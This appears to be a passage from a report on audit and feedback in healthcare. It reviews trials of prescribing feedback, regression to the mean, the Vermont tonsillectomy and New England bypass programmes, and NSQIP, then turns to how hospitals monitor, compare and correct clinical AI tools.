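*Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 56 trials, found larger average effects than the English and Canadian letters had achieved. Its search ran to May 2024, almost four years later than Cochrane's.

| Outcome | Trials | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
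| All antibiotic prescribing | 21 | 11% | 5% to 16% |
| Unnecessary prescriptions | 16 | 23% | 13% to 32% |
| Overlong courses | 4 | 13% | 6% to 19% |
| Broad-spectrum antibiotics | 17 | 17% | 7% to 25% |

Feedback can be much more intensive than a letter. In a Chinese trial of 25 rural hospitals, also described by Ivers and Foy, doctors in the top tenth of antibiotic prescribers had to explain their prescribing at monthly meetings. The programme also trained doctors and educated parents. Among children with colds and similar infections, the share who got antibiotics fell from 82% to 40% with the programme and from 75% to 70% under usual care. After adjustment, the programme's effect was a reduction of 29 percentage points.

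For total prescribing, the I² in the meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues was 97%, so the effect of a new programme could easily fall outside the confidence interval of 5% to 16%.

*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* reports six trials of feedback on low-value care, meaning care that does patients little or no good. Feedback multiplied the odds of such care by 0.82 on average. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects for a new programme, was 0.48 to 1.40. If 30% of patients were getting a low-value test, the average effect would reduce that to 26%, but in a new setting the share could plausibly end up anywhere from 17% to 38%. A hospital group that introduces feedback should therefore measure the effect at its own sites.

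### Average gains and the gap between sites

All of these figures are average effects, and an average gain need not narrow the differences between sites. Suppose that five hospitals measure how often staff check a sepsis alert within 15 minutes. Feedback could raise their average by six points in very different ways:

| Hospital | Before | Equal gains | Larger gains at the bottom | Larger gains at the top |
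|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 56% | 65% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 66% | 70% | 62% |
| C | 70% | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| D | 80% | 86% | 80% | 93% |
| E | 90% | 96% | 90% | 99% |
| Average | 70% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Gap between A and E (points) | 40 | 40 | 25 | 49 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 14 | 14 | 9 | 18 |

Ivers and Foy want feedback to improve everyone's practice and also to "tighten the bell curve". They warn that it could instead widen the spread if only well-resourced, high-performing teams have time to act on it. A trial that reported only the average could not distinguish these outcomes.

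*What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* explains that a health service can either concentrate on the poorest performers to close the gap or spread its effort to raise the average. Hallsworth and colleagues did the first, writing only to high prescribers. If other practices carried on as before, the letters must have narrowed the gap between the two groups. But the researchers excluded practices with extreme rates, to avoid writing to those with faulty data or unusual patients, so some of the practices furthest from the rest got no letter.

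Cochrane found, by comparing trials, that feedback works better where performance starts low. This doesn't show that feedback usually narrows gaps between doctors. Where most doctors start low, feedback could work well without helping the worst of them more than their colleagues.

Gaps can also shrink because high performers have little room to improve. In the Cochrane meta-analysis, feedback multiplied the odds of desired practice by 1.47. The same change in odds at every hospital in the example would raise A from 50% to 60% but E only from 90% to 93%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 33.

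The gap between sites can narrow because the best sites get worse, so a narrower gap isn't always an improvement. Feedback that shows only the average gives people who are better than average no reason to improve and may tempt them to relax. Schwartz and colleagues say that guidance discourages using the average as the only comparison, and their letter gave doctors a more demanding target as well as the median.

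### Trials that measured the spread

Berwick and Coltin (1986) reported the effect on variation directly. They studied doctors in a health maintenance organisation, a US insurer that also provides its members' care, and measured how often the doctors ordered 12 common blood tests and X-rays. They used a crossover design, which tries different interventions in different periods, to compare three approaches: confidential feedback on how a doctor's use of tests compared with colleagues' use, feedback on how often the tests found something abnormal, and education about the tests.

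During 16 weeks of feedback on use, testing fell by 14.2%. The other two approaches had no consistent effect. The researchers measured variation between doctors with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Intervention | Fall in the coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Feedback on use | 8.3% |
| Feedback on abnormal results | 1.3% |
| Education | 2.3% |

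The coefficient of variation has to be read alongside the average. In the five hospitals with equal gains, it falls by 8% only because the mean rises, while the gaps between hospitals stay the same. It fell by about as much in Berwick and Coltin's study, but there the mean also fell, which on its own would have increased the coefficient. If average use was 100 tests with a standard deviation of 40, the reported changes would give an average of 86 and a standard deviation of about 31, so doctors' use of tests would have become more alike. But the changes in variation were inconsistent across the 12 tests, and less testing is an improvement only if the tests avoided were unnecessary.

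Schwartz and colleagues did not analyse the spread as an outcome, but they published enough figures to calculate it:

| Prescriptions per 1,000 visits | No letter: before | No letter: after | Letter: before | Letter: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-prescribing third of doctors | 105.5 | 112.7 | 100.8 | 100.4 |
| Lowest-prescribing third | 27.0 | 30.9 | 26.8 | 29.6 |
| Gap between the thirds | 78.5 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
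| Standard deviation, all doctors | 35.2 | 42.0 | 33.1 | 39.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The gap between the highest and lowest thirds shrank by about three prescriptions among doctors who got the letter and grew by about three among those who didn't. After adjustment, the letter reduced prescribing by 7% in the highest third and by 4% in the lowest. Yet the standard deviation across all doctors rose by 18% with the letter and 19% without, so the doctors as a whole did not become noticeably more alike.

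Both results can be true because differences within the highest third grew. Among the doctors in that third who got the letter, the standard deviation rose from 26.0 to 44.9, so some probably cut back while others prescribed as much as before or more. Some of the rise in both groups may have occurred because the researchers removed the 1% of doctors with the highest pre-trial rates but kept those whose rates became extreme later.

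The spread also grew more among doctors whose letters contained case-mix-adjusted comparisons than among those whose letters contained raw ones. Both groups started with a standard deviation of 33.1. Six months later it was 41.3 with the adjusted comparisons and 36.9 with the raw ones. A few extreme prescribers could have caused this difference, but it does not support the idea that outlying doctors move closer to their peers when the comparison is fairer.

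## Improvement programmes without randomisation

Two well-known successes of audit and feedback come from programmes that had no randomised control group. Tonsillectomy rates in Vermont fell by 46% over four years, during which researchers began showing doctors how their areas compared. Deaths after heart bypass surgery in northern New England fell by 24% after hospitals started sharing their results. In randomised trials, feedback on antibiotic prescribing reduced it by about a tenth on average.

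The before-and-after figures may overstate the effect of feedback, because some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Care may have been improving everywhere. Or a programme may have started in places whose results were unusually bad at the time and would have moved back towards the average without it (regression to the mean).

### Second opinions in Morrisville

After mapping Vermont's surgery rates, Wennberg's team took the figures to the state's medical association, hoping that doctors would re-examine their reasons for operating. In the preface to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Children's Health Care in Northern New England*, by Goodman, Morden and colleagues, Wennberg recalls the estimate that more than 60% of children in Morrisville had their tonsils removed by age 15.

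The team published the outcome in *Pediatrics* in 1977. Between 1969 and 1973, tonsillectomy rates in the 13 hospital service areas fell by an average of 46%. In Morrisville, which had the highest rate, doctors reviewed their criteria for operating and began to require a second opinion before surgery. In the other 12 areas, the researchers could not document a link between the feedback and the fall.

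Accounts of the fall in tonsillectomies can easily leave out those 12 areas. The Incidental Economist's *What the Reduction in Tonsillectomies Teaches Us About Medicine* describes how doctors in one high-rate town changed their practice after Wennberg presented the data. That matches what happened in Morrisville but doesn't explain the fall across the state.

Tonsillectomy was becoming less common throughout the US. Wennberg (1974), in *Vermont Surgery Study, 1969-1971*, noted that rates had been high since the 1930s and had begun to decline only in the past decade. According to Mahar, half of American children had the operation in the 1930s and 1940s, and a quarter did by 1973. Freeman, Jekel and Freeman (1982), in *Changes in age and sex specific tonsillectomy rates*, found that the national rate of combined tonsil and adenoid removal fell significantly between 1970 and 1977 in both sexes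 and every age group. Some of Vermont's 46% decline would therefore have happened without feedback, though these sources don't show how much.

The national trend can't explain why Morrisville went from the highest rate in Vermont to one of the lowest. Wennberg also recalls that most of the statewide change came from high-rate areas. Successful feedback would produce that pattern, but so would regression to the mean.

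### Regression to the mean

A hospital's measured result reflects its lasting performance plus temporary influences, such as a run of very ill patients or a month with too few nurses. The hospital with the worst result in a group has probably had bad luck as well as weak performance. The bad luck is unlikely to repeat, so its next result will probably be better even without a programme. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this improvement can easily be mistaken for a programme's effect without an equivalent comparison group.

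If *r* is the share of the variance in measured results that comes from lasting differences, the best forecast is:

$$\text{next result}=\text{average}+r\times(\text{this result}-\text{average})$$

Suppose hospitals in a group give antibiotics on time to an average of 70% of patients with sepsis, and one hospital manages only 60%. If half of the measured differences are lasting, *r* is 0.5, and we should expect the hospital to go from 10 points below average to 5 points below, or 65%, with no intervention. If its managers send staff a feedback report and the rate rises to 66%, the report probably accounts for about one of the six points gained.

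The size of the audit affects *r*, which has the same formula as I². The next table assumes that the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and that the hospital again measures 10 points below average:

| Patients audited per hospital | Chance error (standard deviation) | *r* | Expected gap next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 points | 0.2 | 2 points |
| 84 | 5 points | 0.5 | 5 points |
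| 336 | 2.5 points | 0.8 | 8 points |

Larger audits don't fully remove the problem, because a hospital's true performance also changes. *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement* followed 14 US veterans' facilities that ranked in the best tenth in 2009 for avoiding overtreatment of diabetes. Seven of them were in the best tenth again in at least two of the next four years, but only one stayed there throughout. If the rankings had been pure luck, about one in twenty would have returned at least twice, so the facilities really did differ. But results were less alike between distant years than between adjacent ones. *Stability of hospital quality indicators over time* found that German hospitals' results also became less stable over longer intervals.

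Regression to the mean can account for much of a programme's apparent success. Medicare penalises hospitals when too many patients return soon after discharge. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* estimates that, among hospitals with a financial incentive to improve, regression to the mean could explain 35% to 48% of the improvement between 2016 and 2019, depending on the condition.

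A manager can guard against mistaking regression to the mean for improvement by using one audit to choose the hospitals that need help and a second audit, before the help starts, as the baseline. The manager can also compare the standard deviation of results across all the hospitals before and after the programme. Regression to the mean improves the results of the hospitals that were worst in the first audit, but other hospitals have bad luck in a later audit and take their place, so the spread across the whole group stays about the same unless something else has changed.

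In Morrisville, regression to the mean could have brought the rate down towards the Vermont average, but it would not normally take it past the average to near the bottom. A burst of operations around 1969 might have pushed it that low for a while by leaving fewer children with tonsils to remove. The new rules on second opinions are a more likely explanation, since they acted directly on the decision to operate. So there is reasonable evidence that feedback led to change in one of the 13 areas.

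### Bypass deaths in northern New England

In 1987, after the US government published hospitals' death rates for Medicare patients, hospitals in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed a group to study their own results in bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the group's first 3,000 or so operations, death rates adjusted for patients' risk ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% between hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% between surgeons.

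Chance probably produced much of the range between surgeons. The region had 23 heart surgeons, so 3,000 operations come to about 130 each. A surgeon with a true death rate of 4% could easily record anything from 1% to 7% over that many operations. Some surgeons might also have had sicker patients, so O'Connor, Plume and colleagues (1991), in *A regional prospective study of in-hospital mortality*, tested whether case-mix alone explained the differences. The differences persisted after the group adjusted for risk and reviewed how complex each patient's artery disease was.

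The group then tried to reduce deaths across the region in 1990 and 1991 by giving surgeons and hospitals feedback on their outcomes, training staff in quality improvement and arranging visits between hospitals. Its report, *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (1996), covers every heart surgeon in the three states and 15,095 consecutive patients from July 1987 to July 1993. Among the 6,488 patients who had surgery after the programme, there were 74 fewer deaths than expected, a 24% reduction. This works out to about 308 expected deaths and 234 actual ones, or roughly 4.8% and 3.6% of patients.

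Regression to the mean is a weak explanation for the 24% fall. It could account for improvement among the surgeons with the worst early results, but the figure covers all the surgeons, including those whose early results were unusually good. It could matter only if results across the whole region had been unusually bad before 1990.

A general trend is a much stronger rival. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, examined all 12 Massachusetts hospitals that performed heart surgery, apart from a veterans' hospital. Massachusetts borders Vermont and New Hampshire but had no statewide reporting of surgical outcomes:

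| Massachusetts | 1990 | 1992 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital after bypass surgery | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Fall since 1990, unadjusted | – | 26% | 30% |
| Fall since 1990, adjusted for risk | – | 35% | 42% |

The adjusted figures come from administrative records, so they could exaggerate the improvement if hospitals had started recording more diagnoses. But even the unadjusted fall was larger than the 24% in northern New England. Among Medicare patients, unadjusted death rates also followed similar trends in Massachusetts, New York, northern New England and the whole country.

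The northern New England programme may still have saved lives. Massachusetts surgeons could have improved for other reasons, or by learning from their neighbours. But the figure of 74 is the difference between expected and actual deaths, and nobody can say how many of those deaths the programme prevented.

The longer record is also inconclusive. Iribarne and colleagues followed 67,942 bypass patients at five hospitals in the region. The death rate fell from 3.4% in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, although patients' predicted risk rose. The researchers attribute the fall to the group's continuing work. However, the rate in the national heart surgery database was also 1.8% in 2017. The region could have outperformed the country only if its patients were sicker than average, and the unadjusted rates can't show whether they were.

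### Hospitals inside and outside NSQIP

The American College of Surgeons runs the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which gives hospitals feedback on many kinds of surgery. Montroy, Breau and colleagues (2016) describe how it works in *Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment in the National Surgical Quality Improvement*. Trained reviewers at each hospital record up to 135 items about each patient, including complications and death within 30 days of surgery. Twice a year, the hospital receives a report comparing its results with those expected for patients with similar risks.

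*“The National Surgery Quality Improvement Project” (NSQIP)* cites early reductions of up to 27% in deaths and up to 45% in complications. *National Clinical Database feedback implementation for quality improvement of cancer treatment* summarises a study of 183 participating hospitals in which both poor and good performers improved. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would have made the good performers look worse. The improvement could still reflect a general trend, since the study had no hospitals from outside the programme for comparison.

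Later studies used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at non-participating hospitals from the change at participating ones. If the complication rate fell from 12% to 10% at participating hospitals and from 13% to 11% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the programme would be zero. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

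Etzioni, Wasif and colleagues (2015), in *Association of Hospital Participation in a Surgical Outcomes Monitoring Program*, applied this design to 345,357 planned hospital stays for surgery at 113 academic hospitals between 2009 and 2013. About half of the stays were at NSQIP hospitals. An odds ratio of 1 means that results changed equally inside and outside the programme:

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
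|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Serious complication | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.03 |
| Death | 1.04 | 0.94 to 1.14 |

The intervals include a small benefit, such as a 6% reduction in the odds of death, but not one near the 27% in the early reports. The main weakness is that Etzioni and colleagues excluded patients treated after a hospital joined or left the programme. They therefore compared long-standing members with non-members, and would have missed any improvement hospitals made when they first joined.

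A study led by Nicholas Osborne addresses that gap by following 263 hospitals from before they enrolled and comparing them with 526 that never took part. AORN's *Hospital Report Cards Don't Appear to Improve Surgical Care* reports that outcomes improved in both groups over three years. The groups did not differ significantly in deaths, serious complications, repeat operations, readmissions or Medicare payments.

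According to MDedge, the American College of Surgeons objected that both studies relied on claims data, which it considers too inaccurate for measuring surgical complications. The objection is reasonable for the infection results, because hospitals can easily fail to code infections. It is weaker for deaths, and neither study found a difference in deaths.

### What hospitals did with the figures

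Osborne concluded that reporting data back to hospitals "is not enough". In the programmes with the best results, staff also agreed on a change in care. Morrisville's doctors made it harder to schedule a tonsillectomy. In northern New England, teams mapped each step of a patient's treatment and watched how other hospitals did the same work. They met three times a year to discuss the region's results, and each hospital received a report that included anonymised outcomes for individual surgeons. They also focused on low-output heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly after surgery, because it was the region's main cause of death after a bypass. Iribarne and colleagues could not determine which of the early measures reduced deaths.

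Montroy and colleagues compared hospitals that only monitored their NSQIP reports with hospitals that also started a formal improvement programme. Their review combined 11 before-and-after studies from 35 hospitals. A risk ratio of 0.55 means that infections became 45% less common:

| Surgical infection | Reports only | Reports and a formal programme |
|---|---|---|
| Near the surface of the wound | 0.81 | 0.55 |
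| Deep in the wound | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| In an organ or body cavity | 1.15 | 0.60 |

To prevent infections, staff in the formal programmes kept patients warm during surgery, gave antibiotics at the right time and controlled blood sugar. In the programme at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California, staff taught ward nurses how to prevent pneumonia, had patients do breathing exercises and cleaned patients' mouths twice a day. They discussed their progress every quarter. Pneumonia fell from 0.8% of patients to 0.2%.

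The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of formal programmes. The nine studies with a programme each came from a single hospital that had used its reports to find a problem, so regression to the mean would have improved their later results. Suppose a hospital has an infection rate of 20%, the average is 10%, and half of any measured difference from the average persists. Its expected rate next time is 15%, a risk ratio of 0.75, even if the hospital changes nothing. The two studies without a programme covered groups of 10 and 16 hospitals, which are less likely to have had extreme results at the start. Montroy and colleagues also warn that hospitals may be more likely to publish successes, and that they could not adjust for changes in case-mix.

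Even so, pairing figures with a specific change in care makes sense. A surgical team can't tell from a high infection rate alone whether to change its antibiotics, its dressings or the temperature of the operating theatre. Someone has to investigate the cause and choose a remedy, and many of these programmes organised that work.

### Tonsillectomy after the feedback

Wennberg had predicted that better evidence about when to operate would reduce practice variation. Researchers defined strict criteria for tonsillectomy in 1984, such as seven throat infections in the past year or five in each of the past two years. Guidelines in several countries still rely on them. Van Munster and colleagues expected their historical review to confirm this prediction, but found no evidence for it. In a 2012 English atlas, for example, tonsillectomy rates still differed sixfold between areas, or 2.9-fold after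 its compilers removed the highest and lowest.

The review could have missed a moderate improvement. Only seven of its 21 articles adjusted for age and sex. Its results give no reason to think that guidelines alone will bring doctors into agreement, but they don't prove that guidelines had no effect.

Overall use can fall a long way while the variation remains. *Effect of the German tonsillitis guideline on indication for tonsil surgery* counted patients whose treatment for recurrent tonsillitis involved a decision about surgery. There were 626 in 2011, nearly all of whom had an operation, and 254 in 2019, a fall of 59%. If every area in a country reduced its rate by 59%, the highest rate would still be the same multiple of the lowest.

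Decades after the Vermont feedback, tonsillectomy rates in northern New England were lower but still varied widely. Goodman reports that between 2007 and 2010, surgeons there removed the tonsils of about 5.5 in every 1,000 children a year, and the highest local rate was 4.1 times the lowest. Children in Lebanon, New Hampshire, were 2.7 times as likely to have the operation as children in Burlington, Vermont, although academic medical centres provided most of the care in both places. Wennberg wrote in the preface to the children's atlas that the pattern was much the same as in 1973.

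Vermont did not continue the feedback, so these later figures do not test the effect of continuous feedback. Wennberg recalls that interest in the statewide data system had waned by the end of the 1970s, and later analyses mostly concerned adults in hospital. For about thirty years, a surgeon in Lebanon or Burlington would have had little chance of learning how local tonsillectomy rates compared with rates elsewhere in the region.

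## Monitoring and correcting AI systems across sites

Hospitals can compare their AI systems only if each hospital measures how its own instance performs. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI now do some testing, but small and poorly funded ones do the least.

### Which hospitals test their AI

The American Hospital Association first asked about predictive AI in its 2023 survey of US hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an analysis of the answers led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. Of more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

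In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 82% of those had evaluated the accuracy of at least a few of their models, up from 80% in 2023. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71%. Nong's figure of 61% is close to the 63%, so it probably leaves out hospitals that tested only a few models, and comparing it with the 82% would overstate the increase.

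The 2024 survey also found that 79% of users evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. That could mean a monthly audit of alerts or a single check of the AUROC.

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, testing in 2023 was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group. In the 2024 answers, testing was similarly less common at small, rural and independent hospitals. Nong points out that hospitals with fewer resources often buy models designed for patients unlike their own. These hospitals therefore have the most reason to test, but a comparison that relies on hospitals to volunteer is likely to miss them.

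### A national registry for imaging AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for US radiologists, runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares imaging AI between sites. It launched the registry in November 2024 (American College of Radiology, 2024). The ACR says the registry now covers 12 uses, including finding bleeding in the skull and blood clots in the lungs. It does not cover sepsis alerts or other AI that works from health records.

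According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits the AI's results, the radiologists' reports, patients' demographics and details of each scan. A language model extracts from each report whether the radiologist found a condition such as a bleed. The registry then calculates concordance, the rate at which the AI's results agree with the reports.

According to the *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025), a facility sees its own concordance beside the national rate, and a hospital group can see the results for all its own facilities, but nobody can see another organisation's figures. A facility can also compare itself with others of the same type, region or trauma level. These comparisons are a rough substitute for case-mix adjustment, and the guide does not mention any such adjustment. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes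 the concordance values in a sample report as raw.

Raw concordance can mislead because it depends on how common the condition is. Suppose an AI system detects 80% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one, and that the radiologists' reports are always right:

| | Bleeds in 5% of scans | Bleeds in 20% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance of the working system | 94% | 92% |
| Concordance of a system that never flags anything | 95% | 80% |

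The working system scores two points lower at the second hospital only because bleeds are more common there. At the first hospital, a broken system that flags nothing scores higher than the working one. To avoid being misled by these scores, a manager can calculate agreement separately for scans with and without a reported bleed.

The report shows a 95% confidence interval around the national rate, which readers could mistake for funnel plot limits. If the national rate is 94% from 100,000 scans, the interval extends about 0.15 percentage points either side. A facility with 400 scans and the same true rate could record a rate 2.3 points away by chance. Many small facilities would therefore fall outside the national interval even if nothing were wrong.

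The registry is more useful for finding causes. It records each scanner's software version, so staff can check whether a fall in concordance began with an upgrade, as the excess recalls did in Scotland. They can also open the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed and judge which was right. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACR, illustrate these benefits with hypothetical cases and do not report measured effects.

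Cost may keep some small hospitals from joining. Registration costs $500, and the Assess-AI fee ranges from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of radiologists and locations.

### Agreement that rises over time

Concordance also depends on how much radiologists trust the AI. If they see its result before writing their reports and start to accept it more readily, concordance will rise even if the AI is no more accurate.

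In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) saw a pattern of this kind at one of two UK National Health Service trusts. They simulated the monitoring of two commercial systems that read chest X-rays. At each trust, four staff members accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 stored X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose at the other.

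The vendors did not update the systems during the study, and the researchers picked the X-rays at random, so the AI is unlikely to have improved. The researchers suggest that staff were becoming too trusting. But staff may instead have learned to recognise correct findings, and acceptance rates alone can't show which happened. The reviewers were radiographers at one trust and doctors at the other, which could also explain why the trusts differed.

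The monitoring system, from a company that employs some of the researchers, also tracks how often the AI reports each finding. It estimates the probability *p* that the AI will report the finding in a patient of a given age and sex, based on earlier cases at the same site. To detect a doubling of the odds, it adds a score for each X-ray to a running total:

$$W=\ln\frac{2^{\,y}}{1+p}$$

Here *y* is 1 if the AI reports the finding and 0 if it does not. The scores for two patients would be:

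| Expected probability (*p*) | AI reports the finding | AI does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| 40% | +0.36 | −0.34 |

An unexpected finding raises the total more than an expected one. In the standard version of this chart, the total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise. The researchers set the alarm level by simulation, so that a stable system would set it off about 5% of the time.

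Adjusting only for age and sex leaves out most of case-mix. If a hospital opened a trauma centre, it would see more injuries, and the chart could signal a fault even though the AI system was working correctly. The chart also compares each site with its own past, so it would not reveal a fault present since installation.

Luis and colleagues could not compare this part of the results between the trusts because the system deleted its raw data after 30 days and they extracted the second trust's data too late. A hospital group that wants to compare instances of a system needs to agree before it starts on how long to keep scores and settings.

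### Hospital standards and the FDA

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance advises each hospital to monitor its own tools, to check most often the ones that inform clinical decisions, and to report the results to its leaders and, where appropriate, the vendor. It does not create a shared set of performance data, so it offers no adjusted comparison of sites.

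It does recommend that hospitals report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns and share them. Such reports can reveal a dangerous fault but are a poor basis for comparing hospitals. Ten reports from one hospital could mean that its AI is worse or that its staff are more vigilant. And if an alert misses a few more sepsis cases each month than it should, staff may never notice anything to report.

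The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification of how hospitals govern and monitor AI. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports the first award. The program does not certify individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Two certified hospitals can therefore run the same tool with very different results. The ACR plans to accredit radiology facilities on similar grounds, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

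The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI tools as medical devices but is still working out how to measure their performance in use. When it asked for suggestions, the American Hospital Association replied that vendors and developers should meet standards for evaluation after deployment that depend on the tool's risk. In November 2026, the head of ECRI, a non-profit organisation, said that the FDA had hired it to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI has not announced what data it will collect, whether it will adjust for case-mix or which hospitals will see the results.

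### Choosing a correction

Once a hospital finds a fault, the right correction depends on its cause:

| Correction | When it fits | Who usually has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data mapping | An input is missing or linked to the wrong field | Hospital's technical staff |
| Change the threshold | The ranking is good, but there are too many false alarms or missed cases | Hospital, sometimes with the vendor |
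| Refit the model | The ranking is poor for these patients, and the data are sound | Vendor, or hospital if the product allows it |
| Return to an earlier version | Performance fell after an update | Vendor and technical staff |
| Retrain staff | The alerts are useful, but staff ignore or misuse them | Department managers |
| Withdraw the system | It is unsafe, or nothing else has worked | Hospital's leaders |

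Researchers have measured the effects of some of these options, mostly on stored data. Repairing the data for the readmission model, changing the thresholds of the mammography system Mia and refitting the brain injury model each helped, though Mia also missed some cancers with its new thresholds. Coombs and colleagues also list pausing a system and returning to an earlier version, but give no figures for either.

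Data repairs should come first, because other corrections can hide a data fault. Suppose a sepsis model receives no lactate results, so its scores are too low and it misses cases. The hospital lowers the alert threshold until the model catches enough cases. A year later, someone repairs the lactate feed, scores rise, and the low threshold produces many false alarms. Whoever repairs an input therefore needs to recheck the threshold and any local fitting done while the input was missing.

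Returning to an earlier version can also fail if something else has changed in the meantime. For example, the older version might not suit a scanner that the hospital has upgraded.

Youssef and colleagues suggest that a hospital refitting a model use the data from the model's silent period. They argue that even a small amount of local data can help. But a small hospital may see few sepsis cases in a month, so it should leave some of them out of the refitting and use them to check that the refitted model is better.

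Some problems call for a change in what a hospital does with a prediction. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a scheduling tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments and double-booked their slots. Its inputs included ethnicity and financial class, so disadvantaged patients could have had less time with a clinician. The health system instead offered patients who were likely to miss appointments flexible times, video visits and help with transport.

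Hospitals should decide in advance when they will suspend a system. The ACR's 2026 guidance on imaging AI tells sites to define these stop rules. For example, suppose 20% of a sepsis model's alerts are usually correct. The hospital could suspend the model if fewer than 12% of 300 audited alerts are correct, a result that chance alone would almost never produce. Health Data Management adds that someone needs the authority to suspend the system, and someone must decide when it is safe to switch it back on.

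### Equal alert rates and unequal care

A manager who adjusts thresholds until all hospitals alert equally often sets a relative standard, like the one the New York tonsil examiners may have used, and this can make care less equal. In this invented example, two hospitals run identical instances whose predicted risks are correct:

| Predicted risk of sepsis | Patients at A | Sepsis cases at A | Patients at B | Sepsis cases at B |
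|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 1,000 | 25 |

Both hospitals start by flagging every patient whose risk is at least 10%. A flags 300 patients and B flags 100. To equalise the rates, the manager raises A's threshold so that A flags only the 100 patients with a 40% risk.

A patient with a 10% risk now triggers an alert at B but not at A, and A's alert misses 20 more cases of sepsis. The summary figures would not show the problem, because each hospital flags 10% of its patients and sensitivity is 60% at A and 64% at B, much closer than the 90% and 64% before the change.

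Lowering B's threshold to match A's original rate would also be a poor choice, because B's staff would have to check 200 extra alerts for patients with a 1% risk to find about two cases.

A fairer rule is to alert staff at the same predicted risk at every hospital. Hospitals may still need different score thresholds, because locally fitted models can give different scores to patients with the same risk. The group must first check calibration at each hospital, using the same outcome label.

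The same risk threshold can still create too much work for A's staff, who have three times as many alerts to check. If the group can't give A more staff, it may have to raise A's threshold after all. It should then record that A's patients get fewer alerts because of a staff shortage, so that nobody later takes the lower rate as evidence that they need fewer.

### Changing a setting and changing a habit

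Audit and feedback usually depends on persuading many clinicians, each of whom may ignore the feedback. Changing an AI system's threshold takes only one decision, which then applies to every patient. The older trials of audit and feedback are therefore a poor guide to how much a hospital would gain from correcting a setting, but a better guide to how staff would respond to a report on their use of alerts.

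The two kinds of change can also interfere with each other. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year, its alert flags 600 of them, and staff act promptly on half of those alerts:

| | Cases flagged | Staff act promptly | Cases helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| After feedback to staff | 600 | 56% | 336 |
| After lowering the threshold | 700 | 50% | 350 |
| Lower threshold, but staff tire of false alarms | 700 | 43% | 301 |

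The second row assumes a gain of six percentage points, about the mean in the Cochrane review of feedback trials. Lowering the threshold helps slightly more than this gain if staff respond as before, but almost not at all if the extra false alarms make them less responsive. A hospital that changes a threshold should therefore measure staff response as well as sensitivity.

A wrong setting applies to every patient at once. A group with several hospitals can limit the damage by testing a new threshold without showing clinicians the results, then introducing it at one hospital before the rest.

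The people who evaluate an AI system are often not the ones who can correct it. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI made a special committee accountable for evaluating it, and 60% named department leaders. Only 41% named information technology staff, although they are often the ones who can repair a data link. A committee that finds a problem can refer it to someone else, but it needs to know who can fix it.

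It can be unclear who is responsible for even one of an AI system's settings. Hospitals usually choose the threshold for Epic's sepsis alert, but in Scotland the vendor calculated Mia's new thresholds from local data. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to discuss responsibility for monitoring when they negotiate the contract. The contract should also state who may change each setting, how quickly the vendor must respond to a fault, and whether the vendor must announce updates beforehand.

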